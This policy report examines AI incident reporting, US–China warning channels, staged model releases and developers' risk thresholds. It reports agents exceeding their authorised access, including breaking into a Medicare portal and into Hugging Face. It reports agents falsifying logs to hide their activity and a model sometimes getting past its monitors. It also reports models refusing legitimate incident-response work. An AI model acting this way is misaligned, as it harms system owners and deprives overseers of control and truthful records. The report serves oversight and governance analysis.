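Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI already share information about threats and vulnerabilities under a Frontier Model Forum agreement. In February 2026, the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that the six companies had exchanged security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The Forum also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on "dual-use" prompts, which could serve either legitimate research or an attack.

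The Forum says these exchanges led to concrete improvements, but its public updates don't describe any, or show how many warnings the companies sent or how quickly. This report proposes publishing a yearly count of warnings in each category and the typical delay between finding a problem and telling the other companies. It makes sense to keep the jailbreaks secret, but these two figures would be of almost no use to an attacker. Without them, outsiders have to take the Forum's word that the arrangement works.

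The agreement allows companies to share information but doesn't require them to, and it doesn't replace any legal duty. At a May workshop held by the US standards agency NIST, the Frontier Model Forum explained that it is not involved in mandatory incident reporting. A member that has warned its five partners still has to work out which governments it must tell.

### Copying, and who is left out

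Cooperation against distillation, the copying of a model through its outputs, has a more openly commercial purpose. In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Later that year, according to FDD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet planned to share information about such copying.

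Someone who copies a model by questioning it can spread the questions over thousands of accounts and several companies, and may look like an ordinary customer to each company. If Anthropic blocks them, they can move to OpenAI the same day. Companies that compare patterns of use have a better chance of noticing. Stopping copiers helps safety, since a copy may lack the original's safeguards, but it also protects sales, and a warning about suspicious accounts may contain customers' personal data. The companies should keep exchanges about copying separate from safety warnings, with separate rules on how the information is used, so that an argument over commercial motives doesn't discredit both. They should also have competition lawyers check the arrangement.

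Companies outside the Forum, including xAI, Mistral AI and every Chinese developer, are not part of the March 2025 agreement. In February the Forum planned to try sharing with other frontier developers, and in May it was still working on this and "exploring" what it could share with governments. Adding xAI or Mistral looks fairly easy because both sell models in the same markets as the members and would face much the same laws.

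Leaving out Chinese developers is more serious, because a jailbreak that works on an American model may well work on a Chinese one, and people around the world can download several of the best Chinese models. But the objections to including them are also serious. Some of the warnings concern attackers whom the American companies link to China, and the developers that would benefit most from a warning include the ones Anthropic has accused of copying. A detailed warning could also fall under export controls. Warnings are also less useful for open-weight models, because the developer can fix the next version but can't recall copies that people already have.

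Most of these objections concern what a warning contains rather than whether to send one. Under a proposed compromise, once its members have fixed a safeguard flaw, the Forum would send Chinese developers a short description of it through an intermediary such as Singapore's institute, leaving out the working prompts. For example, a notice that filters miss harmful requests spread over several messages would help a Chinese safety team but tell it little about how to build a stronger model. The Forum would not share information about threats or capabilities. Chinese developers would have no obligation to reply, though a one-sided exchange probably wouldn't last.

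### What counts as an incident

When sharing is voluntary, companies decide which problems are worth mentioning. Reporting laws take away some of that choice, but each law defines an incident differently.

| Scheme | What counts | Deadline for the first report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; breaches of fundamental rights; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
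| California's frontier AI law | Theft of or tampering with weights, or loss of control, that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's emergency services office; in urgent cases, a suitable authority such as the police |
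| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as in California | 72 hours | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| OECD common reporting framework | Harm to health, property, communities or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of rights | None | Nobody in particular |

The EU Act requires a report "without undue delay". The exact deadlines come from the code, which its signatories have promised to follow. California already requires companies to meet its deadlines. The OECD's framework, published in February 2025, is a voluntary template with 29 items, seven of them mandatory for anyone who uses it. It is meant to help governments describe incidents in the same way, so that a report from Japan can be understood in Brazil.

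The OECD also defines an AI *hazard* as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. California's definition leaves out most near misses. If an agent takes control of a hospital's computers and a technician stops it before anyone is hurt, California might not require a report, although other developers could learn a lot from it.

All three legal deadlines start when the developer learns of an event, not when it happens. This is reasonable because a company can't report something it doesn't know about, but it also gives a developer that rarely checks what its agents have done more time than a careful one. A duty to review agents' activity within a fixed period would be a useful addition. This duty is only *proposed*, and the right period would depend on how many runs a company has to search.

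The Forum complains that some deadlines leave too little time to find an incident's cause. The EU code largely avoids this problem by calling for several reports, so a company can meet a five-day deadline without knowing the cause. The first report contains what the company knows so far, updates follow at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report is due within 60 days after that.

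### Eighty-four days

The Medicare case is the best-documented test of these rules, because the Australian government has published almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it. Most of this timeline comes from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which uses those documents. Dates are in Australian time.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the United States) | During an internal test, an agent researching medical spending gets past the portal's restrictions and retrieves public and non-public files |
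| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident, after a review of "billions" of agent runs |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, at a public address for security tips |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | The agency's staff find the email during a daily check |
| 14 September | Staff begin to verify the flaw |
| 15 September | The agency informs the Australian Cyber Security Centre |
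| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office, the national cyber coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute have now been told |
| 24 September | Australians learn of the breach from Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, who is at the UN in New York |

*Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, from Tom's Hardware, gives the often-quoted figure of 84 days, which runs from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email. In a single time zone, the delay was 83 days. It had two parts, which matter more than the total. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice what its agent had done, and then at least 29 days to tell anyone in Australia.

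OpenAI said it had spent the second period "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Its review found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. This check was worthwhile, but OpenAI could have sent an initial, incomplete warning first. If the agent had left a way in for others, Services Australia would not have known about it for those four weeks. Altman told Albanese that the company's protocols "were not up to scratch", Tom's Hardware reported.

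How would the case have fared under each of the four schemes?

**The EU code** sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, so a report would have been due by 17 August. It is doubtful that the code applied, because the agent ran on an internal model that European customers couldn't buy, and the files contained aggregate statistics, so the breach may not count as "serious". Even if the code did apply, the report would have gone to Brussels.

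**California's law** would have set a deadline of 27 August, but the breach almost certainly falls outside its definition. Nobody was hurt, the files had nothing to do with catastrophic risk, and there is no public evidence that the agent deceived OpenAI.

New York's law was not yet in force. Its 72-hour limit would have made the reporting deadline 15 August, but its definition would probably have excluded the case for the same reasons.

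**The OECD framework** has no deadline to miss. The breach would count as at least a hazard.

None of the four laws clearly required a report and, more importantly, none would have required OpenAI to warn Australia. Companies report incidents to the regulator that wrote the rules, so a company could comply with all four laws without telling the owner of the affected computers. Australia's breach-reporting rules mostly apply to organisations whose systems or data are affected, but Services Australia hadn't noticed the breach and so couldn't report it. The Australian government is considering AI safety legislation for 2027. A short clause would close the gap by requiring any developer that learns its model has entered someone's system without permission to tell the owner and the national cyber agency within 72 hours, wherever the developer is based.

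A law like that would not address how the warning arrived. OpenAI's email described a "security vulnerability" and went to an inbox meant for members of the public who find flaws. Staff there treated it as a tip and began checking whether the flaw was real. That would have been the right response to a tip, but OpenAI was admitting to something it had done. The email belonged in the second column of the Forum's table, but its subject and address suggested the first.

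Australia then lost another nine days. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible, acknowledged that staff checked the inbox only once a day and that it attracts hoaxes, Tom's Hardware reports. The published messages also show that officials worried OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready. A phone call to the national cyber agency would probably have prevented most of this. Albanese criticised how the notice was given as well as the delay, and his government is examining why its own systems missed the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

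On 16 September, six days after the email, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six reports. The Medicare breach does not appear to have been among them. Tom's Hardware reports that cases affecting others go on what OpenAI calls its "Slow Track", where it promises an initial notice "as soon as possible". Delaying publication while a victim repairs its systems is normal in cybersecurity, but that is no reason to delay telling the victim. A framework that puts publication and private notice on one track should set a separate, much shorter deadline for the private notice.

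### The Hugging Face disclosure

OpenAI's other large incident that summer became public much faster. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI admitted this publicly before the end of July. On 26 August it published the technical report, and two outside organisations published their own findings.

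| | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Who noticed first | OpenAI, in a later review | Hugging Face |
| From the start of the incident to OpenAI's discovery | Up to 54 days | 9 days |
| First public disclosure | By Australia's prime minister, about 14 weeks after the breach | By the victim, within a week |
| Detailed public account | Government documents, released on request in November | Reports by OpenAI and outsiders in August |

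OpenAI deserves only part of the credit for the difference, because Hugging Face had already spotted and announced the attack, so people were looking for the culprit. In Australia nobody was looking, and OpenAI decided how quickly to disclose. Two cases can't prove a pattern, but they suggest that the quality of disclosure depends heavily on whether the victim finds out first. If so, the organisations that most need a prompt warning, such as a public agency with a single mailbox for security reports, are the least able to press for one.

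A large attack on another company fits the EU code's idea of a serious cybersecurity breach much better than the Medicare case does, although the question about internal models remains. The code would have given OpenAI five days from 20 July to report it. The agents also tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report carried by VOA. If those logs were part of OpenAI's own monitoring, the behaviour might meet California's test for deceiving the developer, in which case a report would have been due by 4 August. Incident reports are confidential in both the EU and California, so the public can't see whether OpenAI filed any.

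### A first notice

A good first notice is short and arrives before the company understands everything. Suppose a Northmere agent enters the booking system of a hospital group in another country during a test. This *proposed* notice could go out the same day, following a phone call:

> At 03:10 UTC today, one of our AI agents entered your booking system without permission during an internal test. We stopped it at 05:45. It opened non-public files, and we do not yet know whether they include patient records. Nobody at Northmere instructed it to do this, and we know of no other intruder. We ask that you keep your logs for those hours. The annex lists the network addresses the agent used. You can reach our duty engineer at any time on the number below. We have also told your national cyber agency. We will write again within 72 hours. We will agree a date with you before we publish anything,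 unless other people are in danger.

The hospital can now separate Northmere's traffic from everyone else's, which it might not have been able to do alone. Northmere leaves out the model's name, test score and training details because none of these would help the hospital protect itself. It marks the annex TLP:AMBER, so the hospital can share it with the people who run its systems but not with the press.

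Preparing the contact list takes more work than writing the warning. Northmere needs an up-to-date list of national cyber agencies and AI institutes, with a phone number for a person on duty at each. Governments could keep such a list jointly, and the international network of institutes would be an obvious choice to maintain it. Each country would also have to make sure that someone answers at night.

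### The channel between Washington and Beijing

If the hospital were in China, the most urgent information in Northmere's notice might be that no one had ordered the attack. Without it, Chinese investigators who saw an intrusion from American computers could reasonably suspect the American government. China and the United States agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for this sort of warning, alongside their wider talks on AI.

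US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September and kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Both governments confirmed the agreement after the Washington summit. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and China calls it AI.

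Neither announcement defines an incident. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the earlier American proposal covered incidents that count as national security threats. In November Bessent used a different standard, "serious incidents", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). The Medicare breach, which involved non-sensitive statistics, would probably meet neither standard, but a government that found an unexplained intruder in its health system might disagree.

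Experts who spoke to VOA suggested several ways to decide which incidents warrant a cross-border warning. Paul Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She said both leaders should quickly be told about an incident affecting nuclear command systems.

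Triolo's trigger is the better place to start because a developer can establish within hours whether it has been met, whereas the harm may be unclear for weeks. A warning is most useful before the other side has drawn its own conclusions. The drawback is that agents might often stray into foreign systems, producing too many warnings. The governments could send minor cases in a weekly list and keep the urgent line for cases involving government systems, hospitals, power, finance or anything military.

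The channel also needs staff at both ends. In mid-November it was still unclear from public statements who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng lead the dialogue, and officials prepared its next round, due on 27 November, through the two countries' trade talks, as United Daily News reported. This gives the channel senior attention, but it could also make it depend on the state of tariff disputes, and trade negotiators are not the right people to examine network logs in the middle of the night. Triolo thinks the channel would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps at existing safety institutions.

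The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with a similar problem in 1971 by agreeing to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised event that might lead to a nuclear detonation. The agreement listed the kinds of event that required a warning, and the hotline that carried such messages had been running since 1963. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. A monthly test message would be an easy way to build that habit and to check that someone is reading the messages.

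Developers would have to supply most of the information in each alert. Northmere's government would need to know when the agent was active and what it entered, whether it is still running, how Chinese investigators can recognise its traffic, and how confident Northmere is that no person directed it. It would also need a Northmere engineer on call to answer questions, but not the model's weights, test scores or training methods. Triolo warns that the channel's survival depends on how well both sides protect sensitive information. A fixed form with fields only for the details the government needs would limit what either side could learn about the other's models.

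Triolo puts domestic reporting first because neither country can send a warning about something its companies haven't reported. California's law isn't enough, because it defines incidents narrowly and its reports go to a state office. Until federal law requires reporting, the most an American developer can do is promise to notify its own government within 24 hours of discovering such an intrusion, and permit it to pass the notice to Beijing. Chinese developers would have to do the same for the channel to work in both directions. If either government also uses the channel to complain about deliberate attacks, real alerts will be hard to tell from accusations, so it would be wise to reserve the channel for accidents at first.

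### Penalties and safe harbours

Companies have reason to hesitate before sending these warnings. The Frontier Model Forum writes that sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive advantage. The Medicare case shows that the fear has some basis. OpenAI voluntarily told Australia about the breach, and the government responded with a taskforce that is considering, among other things, whether anyone committed a crime. A general counsel at another developer could conclude that it is safer not to send a warning.

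That would misread the case, since much of the anger was about the delay. But a government that wants early warnings can't rely on every lawyer to read it correctly. A *safe harbour* rule protects people who report promptly from some of the consequences.

The best-known example is in aviation. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to a system run by NASA, which removes their names and publishes the lessons. The aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise an inadvertent violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, though this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. Pilots trust the system partly because NASA has no power to punish them. An AI safety institute that isn't a regulator could collect reports of near misses in the same way and share the anonymised lessons with institutes abroad.

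Anonymity would protect frontier AI developers less well than it protects pilots, because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots and perhaps a dozen frontier developers. Anyone in the industry could guess which developer had an incident involving nearly 700 agents and a model-sharing platform. Removing names would protect companies that report small near misses, but the law would have to protect those that report large events in another way.

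Existing AI laws offer only limited protection to companies that report incidents. California exempts incident reports from public-records requests, and it can fine large developers that fail to report, which makes silence riskier. The EU AI Act's confidentiality rules give no immunity to companies that come forward. In cybersecurity, a 2015 US law shields companies from lawsuits for sharing information about threats, but Congress passed it as a temporary measure and let it lapse for several weeks in late 2025. A developer deciding whether to send a warning would want assurance that the protection will still be in force if someone sues.

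A safe harbour should protect a company's incident report without shielding the company's conduct. Under a proposed rule, a regulator could not use a company's own notice as evidence against it in setting a fine, provided that the company sent the notice within 72 hours of discovery, told the affected party at the same time, and left out nothing it knew to be important. The regulator could still investigate and use evidence from other sources, and the victim could still claim compensation. The protection would not cover intentional or reckless acts. These limits address the fair objection that a developer could otherwise run a reckless test, report the damage the next morning and keep the profits.

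OpenAI would not have qualified in the Medicare case, because it sent its email at least 29 days after its discovery. A company in the same position next year would have a strong reason to call on the first day. For this to work across borders, several governments would have to adopt similar terms, because a promise from the Australian government would do little to reassure a company that fears a lawsuit in California.

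## Timing and staging releases across countries

A prompt warning limits the damage from a model that is already running, but a developer can prevent more of that damage by choosing when to release the model and who gets it first. In a **staged release**, the developer opens the model to a small vetted group, then widens access as evidence comes in. International texts cover most of these steps, but not what happened in June 2026, when a US government order led a developer to shut down two models worldwide three days after launch.

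### Seven steps to a release

| Step | Who asks for it | What developers do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Measure the model against capability thresholds | Seoul commitments; EU code | Practised by the leading American developers, each with its own thresholds |
| 2. Notify authorities | Required in the EU for models above the computing threshold | Also practised voluntarily with the US government |
| 3. Allow outside tests | Hiroshima code; EU code; a US order of June 2026, which is voluntary | Practised, but not for every model or institute |
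| 4. Open the model to a vetted group | EU code, as one example of a safeguard | Practised for the models with the strongest cyber abilities |
| 5. Widen access | EU code, in the same example | Practised, on loosely stated conditions |
| 6. Publish the system card | Hiroshima code, in general terms; California requires a similar report | Practised, usually on release day |
| 7. Keep watching | Hiroshima code; EU code | Practised, though outsiders see little of what companies find |

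Steps 4 and 5 have the weakest basis. The EU code mentions limiting a model to vetted users and expanding access gradually, but signatories can choose other safeguards instead.

The American order of 2 June set a timetable for step 3. Developers can let federal agencies examine a model for up to 30 days before release, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026). Lobbying reportedly cut this period from 90 days to 30, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the order expressly disclaims any power to require licences.

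Thirty days is close to the 20 business days that the EU code treats as appropriate for most evaluations. A developer could therefore fit American, British and European tests into one month if all the institutes started together. If each waited for the previous one to finish, the release would slip by about three months, and the developer would be tempted to skip one of the institutes. A shared start date, which is only a proposal of this report, would remove that temptation.

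Step 6 continues after release day. OpenAI's card for its GPT-6 Astra model has a public change log, which shows, for example, that the company corrected some health scores 19 days after launch because it had set up the test wrongly. Other developers should publish change logs too, so that readers who relied on the old scores can see what changed and when.

### Why "High", "Critical" and "CB-1" do not translate

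Each developer writes its own thresholds. The table lists the most severe ones for biology and cyber, using the 2025 wording for Google DeepMind and Meta.

| Developer | Biological threshold | Cyber threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | *High*: meaningfully helps people with basic training to make known threats. *Critical*: helps an expert create a highly dangerous new one | *Critical*: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too |
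| Anthropic | *CB-1*: significantly helps people with, say, a science degree to make and use weapons that could be catastrophic. *CB-2*: can replace world-leading experts in developing new ones | No formal threshold in its 2025 policies | Stronger safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | *Critical capability level*: gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause severe extra harm | *Critical capability level*: gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause severe extra harm | Stronger security and safeguards |
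| Meta | Helps people with low or moderate skill to obtain known weapons, among other scenarios | Breaks into a fully patched company network unaided, among other scenarios | *High* risk: no release. *Critical* risk: stop development |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | *Yellow line* as an early warning, *red line* for intolerable risk | The same two lines | Yellow: controlled release. Red: suspend development or release |

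Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that trains the Intern models, wrote its scheme with the consultancy Concordia AI. DeepSeek, whose models are better known abroad, does not appear to have published its own thresholds.

The word "Critical" causes the most confusion. OpenAI uses it to describe what a model can do before safeguards are added, so the company could release a Critical model once it judged the safeguards sufficient. Meta's 2025 framework uses it for a risk that the company cannot reduce in the planned release, so the company must stop work on the model. A minister told that two companies each have a "Critical" model could reasonably think the models are equally dangerous, even if one company is about to release its model and the other has stopped development.

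Anthropic's "CB-1" threshold is close to OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, although its name sounds like the bottom of a scale. Both concern people with basic training and weapons that already exist. However, OpenAI's framework measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, which is a different baseline from Anthropic's. Anthropic judged that its Claude Mythos Preview model had probably crossed CB-1, according to *CB Threat Models*, a third-party guide to the model's system card.

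Developers also change their threshold definitions. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that Anthropic's CB-2 threshold once covered models that could help moderately resourced teams backed by experts. The newer wording requires a model that could substitute for the world's best specialists from start to finish. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but on a plain reading the new threshold is harder to reach. Reports that a model is "below CB-2" therefore need to cite the policy version.

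Even a good test may not show whether a model has reached another company's threshold. Northmere, the fictional developer from earlier sections, compared its model with virologists and found that the model had reached Northmere's own biology threshold. But CB-1 and OpenAI's High threshold both depend on how much the model helps a beginner, which Northmere never measured.

Since April 2026, Google DeepMind's framework has included lower "tracked" levels, which trigger an assessment and proportionate safeguards before a model reaches a critical level, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent summary. This should give governments earlier notice if the company tells them when a model reaches a tracked level.

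### Proposals for a common scale

Governments still have no shared thresholds, but the United States is setting one for itself. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the June order has the Treasury and two security agencies use a classified test to define the cyber ability that makes a model a "covered frontier model". Secrecy makes it harder for a company to train its model to the test, but it also means that an allied institute told that a model is "covered" will not know what the model can do.

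Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. OpenAI also says it is working with industry partners on a common rating. Officials could use such a scale to decide whether a newly found jailbreak justifies pulling a model from sale. The developer should not set the score alone, because it has the most to lose from a high score.

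Full agreement on thresholds will probably take years, but companies can make their verdicts comparable sooner. The Frontier Model Forum's guidance on cyber risk already advises members to write threat scenarios that specify the attacker, the technique and the likely damage. Building on that, companies could attach a one-paragraph note to every verdict. The proposed note would state who gains the ability, what they could do with it and against which targets, which existing tools it was compared with, whether safeguards were on, and what the company must do as a result. It would reveal no test questions, and officials could use it to compare two companies without knowing either one's labels.

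### GPT-6 Astra, opened in stages

OpenAI began restricting Astra well before its release. On 7 August 2026, it said it could not rule out that the model had critical cyber ability, and it paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI confirmed the verdict on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the test material might have been in the model's training data. It built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently, and Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. During this test, Astra also found and used two previously unreported flaws. In expert-led sessions, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full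 control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

The release began two days later. Organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak programme got Astra first, and paying ChatGPT users and outside developers were due to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of "alpha testers" who protect critical infrastructure, including the US government, got the strongest cyber functions. OpenAI would not name the testers, according to Forlini's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (2026). OpenAI promised to widen access once it was confident that Astra had "the right calibration".

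Nobody outside OpenAI can tell when a model has reached the right calibration. The company could instead have given the share of harmful requests that get through its safeguards and the share of legitimate defensive work they block. It already measures the first. In its tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Two tests of whether Astra stays within its limits gave opposite results. OpenAI gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol extremely hard hacking tasks and left a tempting target in the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol pursued the target in 56% of runs and Astra in none. In AISI's simulated internet, Astra attacked software outside its permitted scope far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Both results may be accurate, because the tasks and temptations differed. But a company that relied on the first test alone would have concluded that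 Astra was much safer. Six days after launch, OpenAI added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

Step 7 also has a weakness, because monitors can miss misbehaviour. OpenAI monitors Astra's actions and written reasoning after release, and can stop a task automatically. The system card reports that Astra can sometimes get past such monitors when testers instruct it to, and that it is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write down incriminating thoughts. OpenAI has found evasion mainly in tests that asked for it. Still, before a company widens access because its monitors have found nothing, it should show how often they catch misbehaviour that testers have planted.

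### Fable 5 and Mythos 5, closed by order

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June. Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for cyber defenders. On 12 June, as RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

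The government did not publish the directive, its reasons or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely authority. The act allows the Commerce Department to tell a company by private letter that it needs an export licence. The department has often sent such letters about chips for China, but never one this broad. The president's order on AI, issued ten days before the directive, had disclaimed any power to license models, but the Commerce Department achieved a similar effect through a different law.

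According to Anthropic, a report by Amazon researchers prompted the order. The researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. Several, including China's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the code. If that is right, the order denied foreigners access to Fable 5 over a capability they could get from a model they could download. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but CAISI also examined the safeguards before the controls ended and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were very strong.

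Some observers suspected a political motive for the June order. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow two military and surveillance uses of its models, and a federal judge found that those measures appeared designed to punish it, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya. That doesn't prove that the June order had the same purpose, but outsiders could have judged whether it did if the government had published its reasons.

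On 26 June the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* points out that the filter leaves the model's ability intact and does nothing against undiscovered techniques.

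The EU was offered Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation and lost it within days, Chatham House reports. Britain and the EU both lobbied for exemptions, but reports suggested that Washington would not listen to the British, according to Chandler's *Anthropic's Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of 'sovereign AI' Strategies* (2026). Business customers lost a product that some had already built into their software. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised them to find every internal tool that sent requests to either model, including tools that switch to the newest version automatically.

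A developer can't prevent such an order, but it could prepare by recording which vetted users are foreign nationals, so that it doesn't have to cut off every vetted user, and by telling customers which older model will replace the new one. The US government could also give named staff at allied institutes a licence that stays valid under any future order. This would have few drawbacks for the US government, and without it the next order could stop foreign testers from examining a model just when its safeguards are in doubt. All of these measures are *proposed*.

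### GPT-6.1 Astra, shelved before release

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026 but shelved it in September, though no regulator had forced the company to. It did so because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters relayed in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

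Shelving a model also means that the public may learn almost nothing about it, because developers normally publish system cards only for models they release. The missing evidence would be useful to other developers, who may be building models with the same fault, and to customers of a successor, who would want to know whether the company fixed it. A developer that shelves a model should publish a short note on the kind of test the model failed, then report how the next model does on the same test. The note would reveal far less than a full system card. This practice is *proposed*.

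### Who gets in first

The developer currently chooses the vetted group, but the US government can overrule its choice. OpenAI looks for organisations responsible for critical infrastructure but doesn't name them. When access to Mythos 5 partly reopened on 26 June, all the permitted organisations were American, and Anthropic had to coordinate with the government before adding foreign partners. Chatham House says OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models, reportedly at the government's request. A "trusted partners" scheme for certain countries has come up in talks around the G7. Chatham House expects it to increase fears of a security gap between countries with access and those without.

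Foreign institutes cannot count on pre-release access either. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to the UK's AISI, although comparable American organisations had access, according to a Financial Times report relayed by TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. TNW had not verified the report, and Anthropic had given no public reason. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 that month after months of talks, but did not have Mythos 5.1.

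Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute expects more decisions like this one, because the US government increasingly treats the country's lead in AI as a security asset. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and noted that AISI has more overall capacity than its American counterpart. The British government replied that AISI had recently tested Astra before its release. One withheld model may be an exception, but it shows that a voluntary arrangement guarantees little. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex wants governments to make independent testing mandatory. That would bind a developer only in countries where it wants to sell, so a small country acting alone might get the model late.

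Keeping the early-access group small limits the number of accounts that someone could steal or misuse, but nationality is a poor way to choose members. A central bank in Nairobi may run the same software as one in New York, and an attacker can use the same flaw against both. The people who maintain that software should get access first, wherever they live, because every bank that installs their fix benefits. Operators of hospitals, power grids and payment systems should come next, if they can show they will keep their accounts secure.

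Developers could publish these proposed criteria, along with the number of members in each country and the reasons for refusals. They can leave out the members' names, because publishing them would give attackers a list of targets. An outside panel should hear appeals, because a government that is refused can currently turn only to the company and the US government.

### Open weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot restrict access later. Users can remove the safeguards, train the model further and run it where nobody monitors them. Steps 1 to 3 therefore have to come before publication, and testers have to assume that someone will try to make the model more dangerous. Before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained a version to be as harmful as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that even this version did not reach its High capability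 threshold. The EU Act exempts open models from some documentation requirements, but not if they pose systemic risk.

Open-weight developers can still stage a release by offering the model on their own servers for a few months and publishing the weights only if nothing alarming turns up. The EU code mentions this option.

June's events strengthened the case for open models. No foreign government can switch off a model that a hospital in Ghana runs on its own computers, and local engineers can adapt it to languages that American companies neglect. Many poorer countries lack the chips to run the largest models, so they would often depend on a regional provider, but they could choose which one. Open models also help defenders. Forlini reports that when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic's models refused to help with the response, and Hugging Face turned to an open Chinese model.

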